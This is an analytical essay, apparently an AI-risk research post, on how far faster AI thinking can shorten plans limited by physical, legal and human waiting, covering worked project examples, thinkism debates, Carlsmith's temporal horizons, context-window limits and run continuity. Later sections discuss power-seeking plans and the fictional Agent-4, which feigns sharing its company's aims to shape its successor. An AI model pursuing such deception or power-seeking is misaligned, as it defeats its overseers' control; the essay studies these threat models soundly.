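The delay in settling share trades is partly technical and partly legal. Computers can execute a trade in a fraction of a second, but the buyer of a US share normally receives it one business day later. The delay gives firms time to line up the cash and the shares, and to offset purchases against sales so that less has to change hands. Regulators cut it from two business days to one in May 2024 by changing the rules, and they could probably shorten it further.

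Setting up a company is mostly paperwork, so it too could technically be done quickly. The European Commission's *EU Inc* attributes delays of weeks or months when a business expands across borders to the EU's 27 national legal systems and more than 60 types of company. The Commission has proposed a single optional set of rules under which founders could register a company online within 48 hours for at most €100.

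In other cases the law imposes a delay on purpose. Companies planning a large merger in the United States have to notify the government and then wait 30 days while officials decide whether to object. EU rules normally give bidders for a large public contract at least 30 days to submit electronic offers. After choosing a winner, the public body has to wait at least 10 days before signing, so that the losers have time to challenge the decision. Officials can sometimes shorten these periods, but the parties can't pay to skip them, and better software wouldn't help because the delays exist to give people time to think.

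### Physical processes

The Institute for Supply Management, a US association of purchasing managers, surveys factories every month about how far ahead they have to order. In October 2026 the average was 87 days for production materials, 46 for maintenance supplies and 175 for capital equipment such as machines. Deliveries had slowed for 11 months in a row.

These averages measure how far ahead factories order, which can differ from how long goods take to make. A factory may order early to secure a price or because its suppliers are busy. The answers also vary widely. For production materials, 10% of firms bought only about five days ahead, while 7% ordered a year or more ahead and account for 25 days of the 87-day average. A buyer who is willing to pay may therefore get something common in less than a week, while an unusual machine may take a year.

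Some physical processes have a minimum that no supplier can remove. The durations below are rough.

| Process | Duration | Why it has a minimum | What money can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping goods from Shanghai to Los Angeles | 13 days at 18 knots | Doubling a ship's speed takes about eight times the engine power | A plane flies the distance in about 12 hours |
| Making an advanced chip from a blank wafer | About 3 months | Workers and machines build it in layers, through hundreds of steps that each depend on the last | Priority over other customers' wafers |
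| Growing a billion human cells from one | About 30 days | Each cell has to copy its contents before it divides, which takes about a day | Starting with a thousand cells saves 10 days |
| Making a strand of DNA 100 units long to order | Several hours, plus days for checks and delivery | The machine adds one unit at a time | Faster delivery |
| Hardening concrete to its rated strength | 28 days | Cement reacts slowly with water | Quicker mixes, or sections cast in advance |

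Paying more saves time in a different way in each row. A plane replaces the ship, at many times the price per kilogram. Priority at a chip factory removes the time a wafer spends waiting for a free machine, which can be a large part of the three months, but the wafer still has to go through every step in order. Starting with more cells helps only if someone has already grown them, in which case the agent is buying the result of an earlier wait.

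The same is true of anything in stock, so an agent planning for speed would choose ordinary parts over custom ones wherever it could.

The plans that worry people who write about AI risk involve waits of very different lengths. Moving money can now take seconds. Persuading people takes hours or days per exchange, except where software answers for them. New machines take months to get, so a plan that relies on existing equipment is much easier to compress than one that has to build its own.

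### A desk hook, from idea to first sale

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to design and sell a small brass hook that clamps under a desk and holds a pair of headphones. The agent does the research, drawing, writing and ordering, while workshops, couriers and volunteers do the physical work. The table gives assumed times in hours, and the waits include nights and weekends. As in the three-week plan, the agent's work would take a person 120 hours.

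| Step | Comes after | Agent's work | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Study the market and settle the idea | – | 16 | 0 |
| 2. Draw the hook | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 3. Get quotes from five workshops | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 4. Order a prototype | 3 | 2 | 168 |
| 5. Let three people use it for a day each | 4 | 4 | 72 |
| 6. Revise the drawing | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 7. Order the first 100 hooks | 6 | 2 | 504 |
| 8. Design and order boxes | 6 | 12 | 240 |
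| 9. Register the business and open a bank account | 1 | 6 | 120 |
| 10. Build the online shop | 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 11. Arrange photographs, open the shop, get an order | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 72 |

The critical path runs through steps 1 to 7 and then step 11. It contains 66 hours of work and 840 hours, or 35 days, of waiting. The agent can do the other 54 hours of work, on the boxes, registration and the shop, while it waits for the workshops. The boxes take 252 hours including the wait, and the hooks take 506, so the boxes arrive with more than ten days to spare.

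An agent working at human speed without breaks would make its first sale after 906 hours, or 37.8 days. At 10 times human speed it would take 35.3 days, and at 100 times, 35.0 days. Speeding up the agent a hundredfold would save 2.7 days. A person working 40-hour weeks would need about 47 days, so the agent at 100 times human speed would be only about a third faster than a person.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that making the first batch takes 21 days, which is 60% of the waiting. If it took 87 days, the average for production materials in the Institute for Supply Management's survey, the plan would take at least 101 days. If the testers found a fault that needed a second prototype and another round of testing, the plan would take about ten days longer, so getting the drawing right the first time would save more time than thinking a hundred times faster.

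The owner can also pay to go faster. Some workshops quote prices automatically from an uploaded drawing, which removes the 24-hour wait for quotes. A rush order might bring the prototype in three days and the batch in ten. Ordering three prototypes instead of one would let all the testers work on the same day, and booking a photographer on standby and buying some advertising might cut the last wait to a day. With the batch down to ten days, the printed boxes would delay the plan, so the owner would have to buy plain ones from stock. Together, these changes would cut the waiting on the critical path from 840 hours to 360, saving 20 days, more than seven times what the hundredfold faster agent saved.

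Rushing the suppliers makes the agent's speed matter slightly more, because the agent's work is now a larger share of the total time. The rushed plan takes 17.8 days at human speed and 15.0 days at 100 times human speed, and the faster agent is still idle for almost all of those 15 days.

### A digital project with the same amount of work

Now suppose the owner asks for a small program that keeps household accounts, to sell from a website. The job also involves 120 hours of work, and one agent has to do all of it in sequence because there are no long waits to fill. Assume the agent waits six hours for tests and other programs to run.

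| Project | Human speed, no breaks | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk hook, to first sale | 906 hours | 846.6 hours | 840.7 hours |
| Desk hook, paying for speed | 426 hours | 366.6 hours | 360.7 hours |
| Accounts program, until it is ready to sell | 126 hours | 18 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Accounts program, to first sale | 174 hours | 66 hours | 55.2 hours |

Both projects require the same amount of thinking. Compared with an agent at human speed, the agent that thinks 100 times faster finishes the program 17.5 times sooner but makes its first sale of hooks only 1.08 times sooner.

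The last row adds a 48-hour wait for the first customer, since the hook plan also ran until somebody bought one. That wait lengthens the fast agent's project from 7.2 hours to 55.2, so even an entirely digital project can spend 87% of its time waiting for a customer to decide. If the customer were another AI agent, shopping on somebody's behalf and paying by instant transfer, the sale might take seconds and the whole project could be finished in an evening.

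## Whether more thinking can replace waiting

The desk hook takes at least 35 days even for an infinitely fast agent, but only if the agent waits for the same things a person would. A clever agent might avoid some of those waits. If it could work out from the drawing how well the clamp would grip, it would not need to wait a week for the prototype. Premise 3 of the speed argument depends on how often thinking can replace waiting in this way.

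### Kelly's thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks more thinking can replace waiting much less often than enthusiasts suppose. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he expects "not much" to happen the day after the first AI smarter than people appears. He quotes a contrary prediction, in which within hours the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power and works out how artificial proteins fold. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines.

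Kelly thinks the prediction confuses intelligence with work, and he calls the belief that enough thought can solve any problem "thinkism". Without experiments and failures, he writes, "an intelligence can have thoughts but not results". He argues that nobody can find out how cells age by reading and contemplating every published paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulation of a cell can run fast, but somebody still has to check it against real cells, which live at their own pace.

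Kelly concedes that he sees nothing to prevent machines from becoming smarter than people, possibly well before 2045, and he hopes they will speed up discovery significantly. He was more skeptical nine years later in *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017), where he listed five assumptions behind the idea of superhuman AI, including that intelligence can expand without limit, and said there was no evidence for any of them.

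In *Think Twice* (2013), a blogger replying to Kelly agrees that science needs experiments, but thinks an AI could run them faster, run more of them at once, get more out of each and choose better ones. The blogger's most persuasive examples are ideas that came long after they were possible. Ancient civilizations had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody saw a cell through one until the 17th century. These delays happened because nobody had the idea, not because some external process took time, and a faster or better mind would presumably have had it sooner.

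The blogger's other historical example is weaker. *Think Twice* says the Second World War led to the invention of radar, jet aircraft and other things within six years. But Britain had a working chain of radar stations before the war, and the first jet flew a few days before it began.

Kelly and the blogger agree that a superhuman AI would need experiments and would speed up science, but they disagree about how many it would need. The blogger suggests that a better mind might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser mind learns from a thousand, but has no evidence for that ratio.

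### The price of avoiding a wait

Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They grant that a civilization thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which they illustrate with a shopping trip, where a faster ride to the store doesn't shorten the time spent choosing groceries. But they add that a fast mind can use some of its thinking to shorten the slow part.

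Under the formula *T* = *W*/*s* + *C*, avoiding a wait of *c* hours saves time as long as it takes less than *s* × *c* hours of human-equivalent work. A person would just run a one-week test, but an agent at 100 times human speed could spend almost 16,800 human-equivalent hours, about eight years of a person's working life, looking for a way around it and still save time if it found one.

Engineers already replace some testing with thought when tests are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that programmers constantly try out software that doesn't quite work, whereas the builders of a space probe work hard to get it exactly right before launch. This is decent evidence that thought can replace some tests, though probe builders also test the parts for years on the ground.

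Yudkowsky and Soares list six substitutes for waiting, and each works only on problems of a certain shape.

### Answers already in the data

Sometimes existing observations already contain the answer and nobody has noticed. More thinking can find it only when a rival answer would have left different records.

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as their main example. They write that eight years passed before astronomers tested the theory on new data by photographing the stars around the eclipsed sun on 29 May 1919. In their view, the delay did not hold up science, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not.

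Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, so the wait was three and a half years. The eight years count from 1911, when he first calculated how much the sun should bend starlight and urged astronomers to look. He got 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), a little under half of what the finished theory predicts. A German expedition travelled to the Crimea to measure the bending in August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians interned the astronomers. If they had succeeded, they would have found his prediction too small by a factor of about two.

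The corrected history supports both sides. Einstein fixed the mistake by thinking, and his finished theory matched Mercury's orbit without any adjustment. But an agent that trusted his best thinking in 1911 would have acted on a wrong number. Mercury could settle the matter only because astronomers had tracked it for generations and had known about the discrepancy in its orbit since 1859, so Einstein relied on waiting that others had already done.

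The protein problem in Kelly's quotation turned out the same way. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins from their sequences, often sparing a laboratory months of work, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over the previous half century.

Physicists had no such records for the mass of the Higgs boson, which they predicted in 1964. Their theory did not determine its mass, so they had to build a collider to measure it.

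A simulation can also provide an answer. Yudkowsky and Soares mention AIs that learn to pilot robots, sometimes entirely in simulation, and a reader of Kelly's essay objected that experimenting on a digital copy of something is thinking. Kelly replied that people must check the copy at the pace of the original. That's true, but if the copy is good, one slow check can be enough to support a million fast experiments. This is why engineers can design ordinary bridges by calculation, but nobody can yet design a medicine that way.

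### That Alien Message

Yudkowsky made a bold case for learning from little data in *That Alien Message*, a short story from 2008. The stars begin to flicker, one per second, in a pattern aimed at an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The flickers stop after a month and a half, when there have been 4,194,304 of them, and don't resume for ten years. Scientists decide that the pattern is a picture and develop theories of the world it shows. When the second picture arrives, one theory fits. The pictures turn out to be frames of a film from beings who run our universe as a simulation and think far more slowly than we do. Humanity studies them, pretends to be stupid, gets access to their internet and orders proteins from their laboratories. This takes half a billion years of human time, which is three days for the aliens.

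Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He grants that each new bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so choosing among a million equally likely theories takes about 20 bits. A webcam supplies that almost instantly. He therefore suggests that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would already be considering general relativity by the third frame.

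Half a billion years in three days is a speed-up of about 60 billion times. An agent at 170 times human speed would do 17 months of thinking in three days, so the story is a poor guide to what speed alone would do for an agent in 2026.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, objects that the frames don't contain the right information, however many bits they have. Once a mind knows that the apple falls at a constant acceleration, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to frame 2,000. The frames also fit many theories. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To tell these apart, a viewer would need to see that masses attract each other, and two apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is a tenth of that, because of a slip that doesn't affect the argument.)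 A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two masses in 1798, he needed balls weighing up to 160 kilograms and a box to keep out the draught.

titotal attacks a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, as Yudkowsky said only that the theory would be a hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one. For an agent with a plan, though, the stronger claim is the one that matters. Having the right answer on a list of fifty does not tell the agent which one to act on.

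*Think Twice* reports a study in which half the participants recognized Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or 168 bits. They could do this because they already knew his face. Picking one of a thousand familiar faces requires only about ten bits, but nobody could have learned what Napoleon looked like from those 42 pixels. An agent will similarly need little data when it only has to choose among situations it already understands, such as which of three common reasons explains why a supplier has stopped replying.

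### Getting more out of each test

When an agent does need a test, it may find a quicker one. For example, anyone with a satellite can use its clock to test general relativity in less than a day, without waiting for an eclipse. But a quicker test helps only if its result tracks the slower outcome that matters. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats died more often. A heart monitor could show within days that the drugs suppressed them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers then counted deaths over an average of ten months. In the results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on a placebo.

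Unreliable tests can also be good enough if there are many of them. If a test is right 70% of the time and 25 laboratories run it independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. However, if all 25 laboratories use mice, and mice react differently from people, most of the laboratories will get the same wrong answer. Running more tests doesn't help with slow effects either. For example, watching a thousand painted boards for an hour won't show whether the paint peels after five winters.

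Combining tests is the clearest example of thought replacing waiting. Suppose one of 1,000 water samples contains a poison, and a test takes a day. A sensible person might mix half of the samples, test the mixture, and keep halving the group that contains the poison, which takes ten days. An agent could instead number the samples in binary and prepare ten mixtures on the first day. The first mixture would contain every sample whose first binary digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The next day, the ten results would give the ten digits of the poisoned sample's number. The agent would use the same number of tests but finish nine days sooner.

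If two samples contain poison, the method can mislead, because samples 1 and 2 together give the same results as sample 3. Combined tests work only when there are few causes and none of them hides another or produces the same results as another. Torvalds's graphics bug was harder because a screen that stays black after one fault gives no information about the next.

Building a faster instrument can shorten the wait when the apparatus causes the delay. *Think Twice* suggests replacing weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber. The fall from the tower takes about 3.4 seconds and a fall of one millimetre about 0.014, so the small version is about 240 times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ordering a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug on the agent's list, or one that takes instructions by radio. Somebody would first have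 to develop these bacteria, at the speed of living cells, and that could take longer than the time they would save. The collider that found the Higgs boson was approved in 1994 and first ran in 2008. A commenter on *Think Twice* observed that particle accelerators have no "Moore's law", the steady improvement that computer chips have had.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as an example of people spotting a bottleneck and removing it. They write that it finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, which matches the official figures, although the 2003 sequence had gaps that took until 2022 to fill. They also say that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years. The project's 2001 report in *Nature* shows an earlier and faster sprint, with coverage rising from about 10% to more than 90% in some fifteen months, nearly three years before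 the project ended. Automated machines made this possible because many of them could read different stretches of DNA at once. The sprint followed most of a decade of work on maps, methods and equipment.

### Preparing for several answers

The last substitute is to build something that works whichever answer is true. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the first GPS satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. The physicist Neil Ashby instead says that the 1977 test satellite had a clock with a correction that engineers could turn on from the ground. They included the switch because some of the people involved doubted the theory's prediction that the clock would gain about 38 microseconds a day in orbit. The engineers left the correction off for about 20 days, measured a gain within 1% of the prediction, and then turned it on.

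That worked because there were two possibilities and switching was easy. A doctor can't give a patient both the high dose and the low one. The true answer also has to be among the possibilities prepared for. An astronomer in 1914 who prepared for no bending of starlight and for Einstein's prediction of 0.83 arcseconds would not have been ready for the actual value, 1.75.

An agent can prepare for people's answers in the same way. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* proposes that while a model waits for a user to reply, it should plan responses to the most plausible replies, then to the replies to its next message, and so on. The number of responses grows quickly. If every message has *b* likely replies and the conversation has *n* exchanges, the agent must prepare *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ⁿ responses and will use *n* of them.

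| Likely replies each time | 1 exchange | 2 exchanges | 3 exchanges | 4 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 155 | 780 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 1,110 | 11,110 |

If each response would take a person two hours, an agent at 170 times human speed could prepare all 780 responses in about nine hours, less than half of the 19 hours that an email reply takes on average. Preparing 11,110 responses would take it five and a half days, but seven copies working in parallel could finish within the 19 hours because the branches don't depend on one another. The agent may still guess the replies wrong. If it foresees each reply 80% of the time, it will foresee all four only 41% of the time.

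However, such an agent would be foolish to prepare the whole tree, because four fifths of the 780 plans become useless once the first reply arrives. It could get the same effect with 20 responses by preparing only for the five likely replies to its latest message at each exchange.

Preparing also saves very little time in correspondence, because it shortens only the agent's thinking between waits. Four replies at 19 hours each take 76 hours, while the agent would need under three minutes in total to write its four responses as the replies arrive. Preparing is more useful in a phone call, where a three-minute pause would be awkward.

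To shorten the waits themselves, the agent has to change what it sends. It can put the whole conversation into one message, asking a workshop whether it has brass in stock, what it would charge for steel if not, and how soon it could deliver either. Turning three exchanges into one saves about 38 hours, provided the workshop is willing to read a longer email. Some conversations can't be combined this way, such as one with a lender who wants to see a few months of repayments before deciding whether to lend more.

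The agent can also overlap waits that don't depend on each other. If four documents take 3, 5, 2 and 7 days to arrive, requesting them one after another takes 17 days, while requesting them together takes 7. The agent still has to wait for the slowest, which can take a long time when there are many requests. Kooti and colleagues found that just over 90% of email replies arrived within a day, so an agent that needs ten independent replies has about a 35% chance of getting them all within a day.

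### Waits that bring more than information

All of the substitutes replace information, but many waits are for something else. A bank needs its customer's authorization, even if an agent correctly predicts that she would give it. The shop owner in the desk hook plan wants a hundred physical hooks.

Of the 840 hours of waiting in that plan, 264 are for the quotes, the prototype and the testing, which mostly provide information. Even if the agent could infer all of it perfectly, including what each workshop would charge and what each tester would complain about, the plan would still take 576 hours, or 24 days, for the workshop to make the hooks and for a customer to buy one. Perfect foresight would save 11 days, four times as many as thinking a hundred times faster, but more than two thirds of the waiting would remain.

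### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a position between Kelly and the enthusiasts in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagines millions of AI instances, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and asks how much extra intelligence would help when other things are in short supply. The limits he lists are the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, constraints from people (such as laws and habits), and the laws of physics. He expects these to slow AI down a lot at first and less over time, as it finds ways around all of them except the last.

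For biology and medicine, he estimates that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, a speed-up of about ten. He reasons that much of the progress comes from a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that people could often have made them years earlier. He is quite open to a thousand years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of a century in one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others. By Amdahl's law, if minds 100 times as fast bring only a tenfold gain, about 9% of the original time does not speed up at all. Kelly could accept that figure without giving up his main point, since a decade is still much longer than a few days.

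In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to picture a country of 50 million such geniuses that can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He repeats that slow responses from the physical world or from software may hold them back. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse go somewhat further in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

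These forecasts cover whole fields, which have thousands of lines of research and years to build better instruments. An agent with one three-week plan has much less room for this. It can combine its tests and write better emails from the first hour, but building a faster machine would rarely be worth two of the three weeks.

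## Whether the compressed plan fits inside one run

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith sets out when an AI would have a reason to seek power. One condition is an "adequate temporal horizon", which means the agent has to care about results far enough ahead that its plan has time to succeed and it then has time to use the power it gained. For example, an agent whose only aim is to bring someone a coffee within five minutes has no reason to try to take over the world if it can't do so in that time.

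The horizon an agent needs therefore depends on how fast it can do both. If *U* is the number of hours it takes to use the power, the shortest horizon that will do is:

*H* = *W*/*s* + *C* + *U*

If using the result takes 3 hours, the plan with 120 hours of work and 2 of waiting takes 125 hours at human speed without breaks. The agent then has to care about what happens a little over five days from now. At 40 times human speed, a horizon of eight hours is enough. No speed brings the horizon below five hours, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the waiting or the use. For the plan with 240 hours of waiting, the minimum is 243 hours, or about ten days.

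*U* is easy to forget. The agent has to finish the plan and get the payoff within the run. An agent whose aims last only for an afternoon gains nothing by getting money that afternoon if the thing it wants to buy arrives on a later day. Carlsmith expects many plans for taking power to need a fair amount of patience.

Speed makes the most difference to agents with short horizons. Carlsmith thinks companies will build agents for jobs such as making money over the next year, and an agent that really cared about the year's profit could follow a ten-day plan at human speed. He calls this part of the case for long horizons "somewhat hazy" and says it doesn't show that an AI would care about the whole future. A commenter on his post replies that developers will also train AIs to care about the law and about not harming people, which are concerns with no end date. Another says people wouldn't want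 a strict cut-off anyway, since an AI with five minutes to get coffee might find that a much better cup is ready one second later. If they are right, many agents will have long horizons whether or not they think quickly.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's concern is measured in calendar time. Carlsmith distinguishes this from model time, which gives a different result. An agent that cares about everything up to six o'clock benefits from thinking faster and is set back by waiting. If it instead cares about its next two million tokens, speed doesn't help, because the plan takes the same number of tokens at any speed. Waiting doesn't hurt it either, because it writes no tokens while it waits, so a ten-day plan is as good as one that takes an afternoon. Training could plausibly produce either kind of concern.

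### Three limits on a run

An operator can limit a run by time, tokens, or steps (a step is one round of thinking followed by an action). The table shows how much thinking fits under each limit, converted to the time a person would need at 200 words a minute. It leaves out time spent waiting for tools.

| Limit | Thinking that fits at 53 tokens a second | At 750 tokens a second | Time until the run ends at 53 | At 750 |
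|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hours | 95 hours | 1,350 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| A million tokens | 62.5 hours | 62.5 hours | 5.2 hours | 22 minutes |
| A thousand steps of 500 tokens | 31 hours | 31 hours | 2.6 hours | 11 minutes |

A faster agent gets more done only under the time limit. Under the other two it does the same amount and stops sooner.

Most runs eventually reach the token limit set by the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of a million tokens for its newer models and 200,000 for the rest, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for the model released in September 2026. Instructions, tool results, images and the model's reasoning all take up space in the window. If half of what an agent accumulates is documents and tool results, a million-token window is full once the model has written 500,000 tokens, which takes 11 minutes at 750 tokens a second.

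Three weeks of planning is 120 hours of thought. At 200 words a minute, that comes to 1.44 million words, or 1.92 million tokens, which fills nearly two one-million-token windows. The total depends heavily on the human rate. If the person's work was steady typing at 60 words a minute, the plan takes 576,000 tokens and fits in one window. If silent thought amounts to 4,200 words a minute, the plan takes about 40 million tokens and fills forty windows.

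Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* describes a window large enough to hold everything a long-running agent has done, without summaries. It will be large enough for many jobs, but the agents that attacked the weakened AES cipher produced a billion tokens, enough to fill a thousand such windows.

An agent trying to finish within one context window might not know how much of the window is left. Anthropic's system gives a running count of remaining tokens to only two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers can give some newer models an explicit budget, and any agent could make its own rough estimate.

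### Carrying a plan past the window

When the context window fills, the model stops writing unless the harness makes room, usually by summarising the earlier text, which developers call *compaction*. Anthropic warns that it is hard to know which tokens later steps will need, and that the agent can recover removed tokens only if they were stored. One Anthropic customer says that "details vanish" when compaction starts after an agent has spent 100,000 tokens searching through logs and code.

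A faster agent fills its context window and has to summarize more often. In a full day of writing, an agent at 750 tokens a second would fill 65 windows, and one at 53 would fill between four and five. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, that detail has a 36% chance of surviving twenty summaries. The fast agent would reach its twentieth summary in about seven and a half hours and the slow one in more than four days, but both would be equally far through the work.

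Better storage reduces the loss. OpenAI's announcement of its new model, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an experimental Codex feature that lets the model keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. Astra can also make better use of a nearly full window. On a test of finding one of eight similar passages in a long conversation, it scored 96.3% when the text was 512,000 to a million tokens long, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

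Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out, suggest that continuity can help an agent a great deal. Willison reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. OpenAI's harness was also cheaper, at $19,000 against $26,000. It changed two settings at once, so we can't say how much each contributed, but an agent that has to rediscover its own conclusions is clearly at a disadvantage.

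Existing tests may hide the problem. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* suggests that the tasks behind METR's time horizons may happen to need little memory. People rely on remembering particular events to keep track of the many parts of a big job, and a three-week plan with several suppliers would depend on this much more than a programming puzzle does.

### Waiting without stopping

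When a language model writes a request for a tool, the harness carries it out and then sends the model the text so far with the result added. The model does nothing for that agent in between. It gets the same kind of input after a three-second wait for a web page as after a three-day wait for a landlord's letter, apart from any dates in the text.

The simplest way to handle a long wait is to leave the harness running until the answer comes. This used to be fragile. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a common design in which the harness ran in the same container as the agent's programs, so the run ended if the container failed.

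Newer designs let the agent pause and resume. They log every model call, tool call and result outside the container, and the system can rebuild the whole run from that log at any point. AI Engineer (2026), in an account of a talk by Lance Martin, gives the rule that the record must outlive the process doing the work. ZenML's *Evolution of Agentic Infrastructure* lists "idle", when the agent is waiting for a user, as one of the four normal states of such a session. Resuming is cheap, since even Astra's largest permitted input, 922,000 tokens, costs $9.22 to read again, or 92 cents if OpenAI still has it in its cache.

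The agent can also leave notes for a later instance. In an experiment by Anthropic, one agent split a software project into a list of tasks, and a coding agent worked through them one at a time, recording its progress in files for the next session.

The agent often doesn't need to stop when it has a question. Astra can ask its user in Codex and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes a sensible assumption where it can, but waits before any decision with serious consequences.

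A run doesn't have to end because the agent is waiting for something outside its control. It does have to end if the operator closes every run after eight hours, or if the agent's aims include a deadline and that deadline arrives.

### Whether a resumed agent is in the same run

A run ends when the agent stops or someone stops it. If the work is interrupted, it can be harder to tell whether the run has ended. It then helps to look separately at the model's weights and the text in its context window, which, apart from chance, determine what it writes next.

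| What happens | Same weights? | Same text? | One run by the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent waits three seconds for a web page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It waits three days for an email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its computer crashes, and another reloads the full log | Yes | Yes | No |
| Its window fills, and it continues from a summary | Yes | In part | Yes |
| It stops, and a new instance continues from its notes | Yes | In part | No |
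| The operator stops it and gives the full log to a newer model | No | Yes | No |

The definition separates runs in an odd way for an argument about aims. After the crash, the model receives exactly the text it would have received anyway, so nothing that could affect its next word has changed, but the definition counts this as a new run. An agent that continues from a summary is still in the same run, even if the summary left out half of what mattered, while a new instance whose notes contain the same words counts as a separate run despite being in an identical position.

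In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani distinguishes long-running execution, where a process runs for hours or days and may call the model thousands of times, from persistent agency, where an agent has an identity and a memory that outlast any one task. He adds that real products blur the two.

Where an aim comes from matters more than whether the plan fits in one run. If training put the aim in the weights, every instance has it. The plan could then stretch over a hundred runs, provided that notes recorded its progress, and fitting it into one run would add fairly little. If the aim arose in the text, perhaps from a user's instruction or a conclusion the agent reached along the way, it lasts only as long as it stays in the text. It can be lost after an hour if a summary leaves it out, or survive for a month if the text is reloaded in full.

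The speed argument is most useful for aims that arise in the text, but such an aim is protected when the plan is short enough that it doesn't need to be summarised. That means less than about a million tokens, however many hours the plan takes. Speed would still help if the operator set a time limit on the run.

### Agent-4

The distinction came up in a dispute about Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. A fictional company called OpenBrain trains a series of models. It never really finishes training Agent-2, because it updates the weights daily with data produced by the previous day's version. Agent-4, a later model and superhuman AI researcher, pretends to share the company's aims and prepares to shape its own successor.

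One critic objected in an online discussion that Agent-4 is a different kind of thing from existing models, because last week's instance of Claude had no way to pass anything on to this week's. The critic took Agent-4 to be a single context, or a single rollout (run), in which anything that happens can affect everything after it.

The critic saw no real need for companies to join contexts up like this, and several reasons not to. Programmers want a tool that behaves the same from week to week. Training that improves one skill often damages another. Being able to restart an agent at any time is also very useful. And an agent that ran for many times longer than it had in training would be more likely to drift from its original behaviour, though the critic thought it might well just become incoherent.

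The replies disputed different parts of this. One reply was that a company could store earlier versions of the agent, as programmers do with software, and restore them when something broke. A defender of the scenario expected the pressure to win a race to outweigh the drawbacks. They thought the company would still have copies without memories, but would give the most important research to one huge group of instances that kept learning together. Someone else imagined layers of memory for teams and projects on top of a large shared base, with the instances synchronising every few weeks.

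Another participant thought the single fresh run would matter much more if nobody solved *continual learning*, a model's ability to keep learning while people use it. But laboratories are openly working on it, and this participant found it very implausible that anything equivalent was still five years away. If the laboratories succeed, every new run will start with what earlier runs learned, and the agent's goals may carry over too.

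Later developments have somewhat weakened the case of the critic who dismissed OpenAI's memory feature as mostly a toy. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents can use at the same time and carry from session to session. However, these stores are text files and don't change the model's weights. Developers can also see which agent wrote each entry and restore an earlier version, which is very different from Agent-4's situation.

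Speed does less to answer the worry about wandering, because how far a run exceeds anything in training depends on its tokens and steps. If a model's longest training task took 200,000 tokens, then a plan of 1.92 million is almost ten times as long, whether it takes ten hours at 53 tokens a second or 43 minutes at 750. Better training is a more promising answer. A separate discussion of the subject argued that long tasks require consistency, since an agent that changes its mind every five minutes can't finish one. Companies are training agents on longer and longer jobs, so an agent able to complete a three-week plan would presumably have learned to stay on course for that long.

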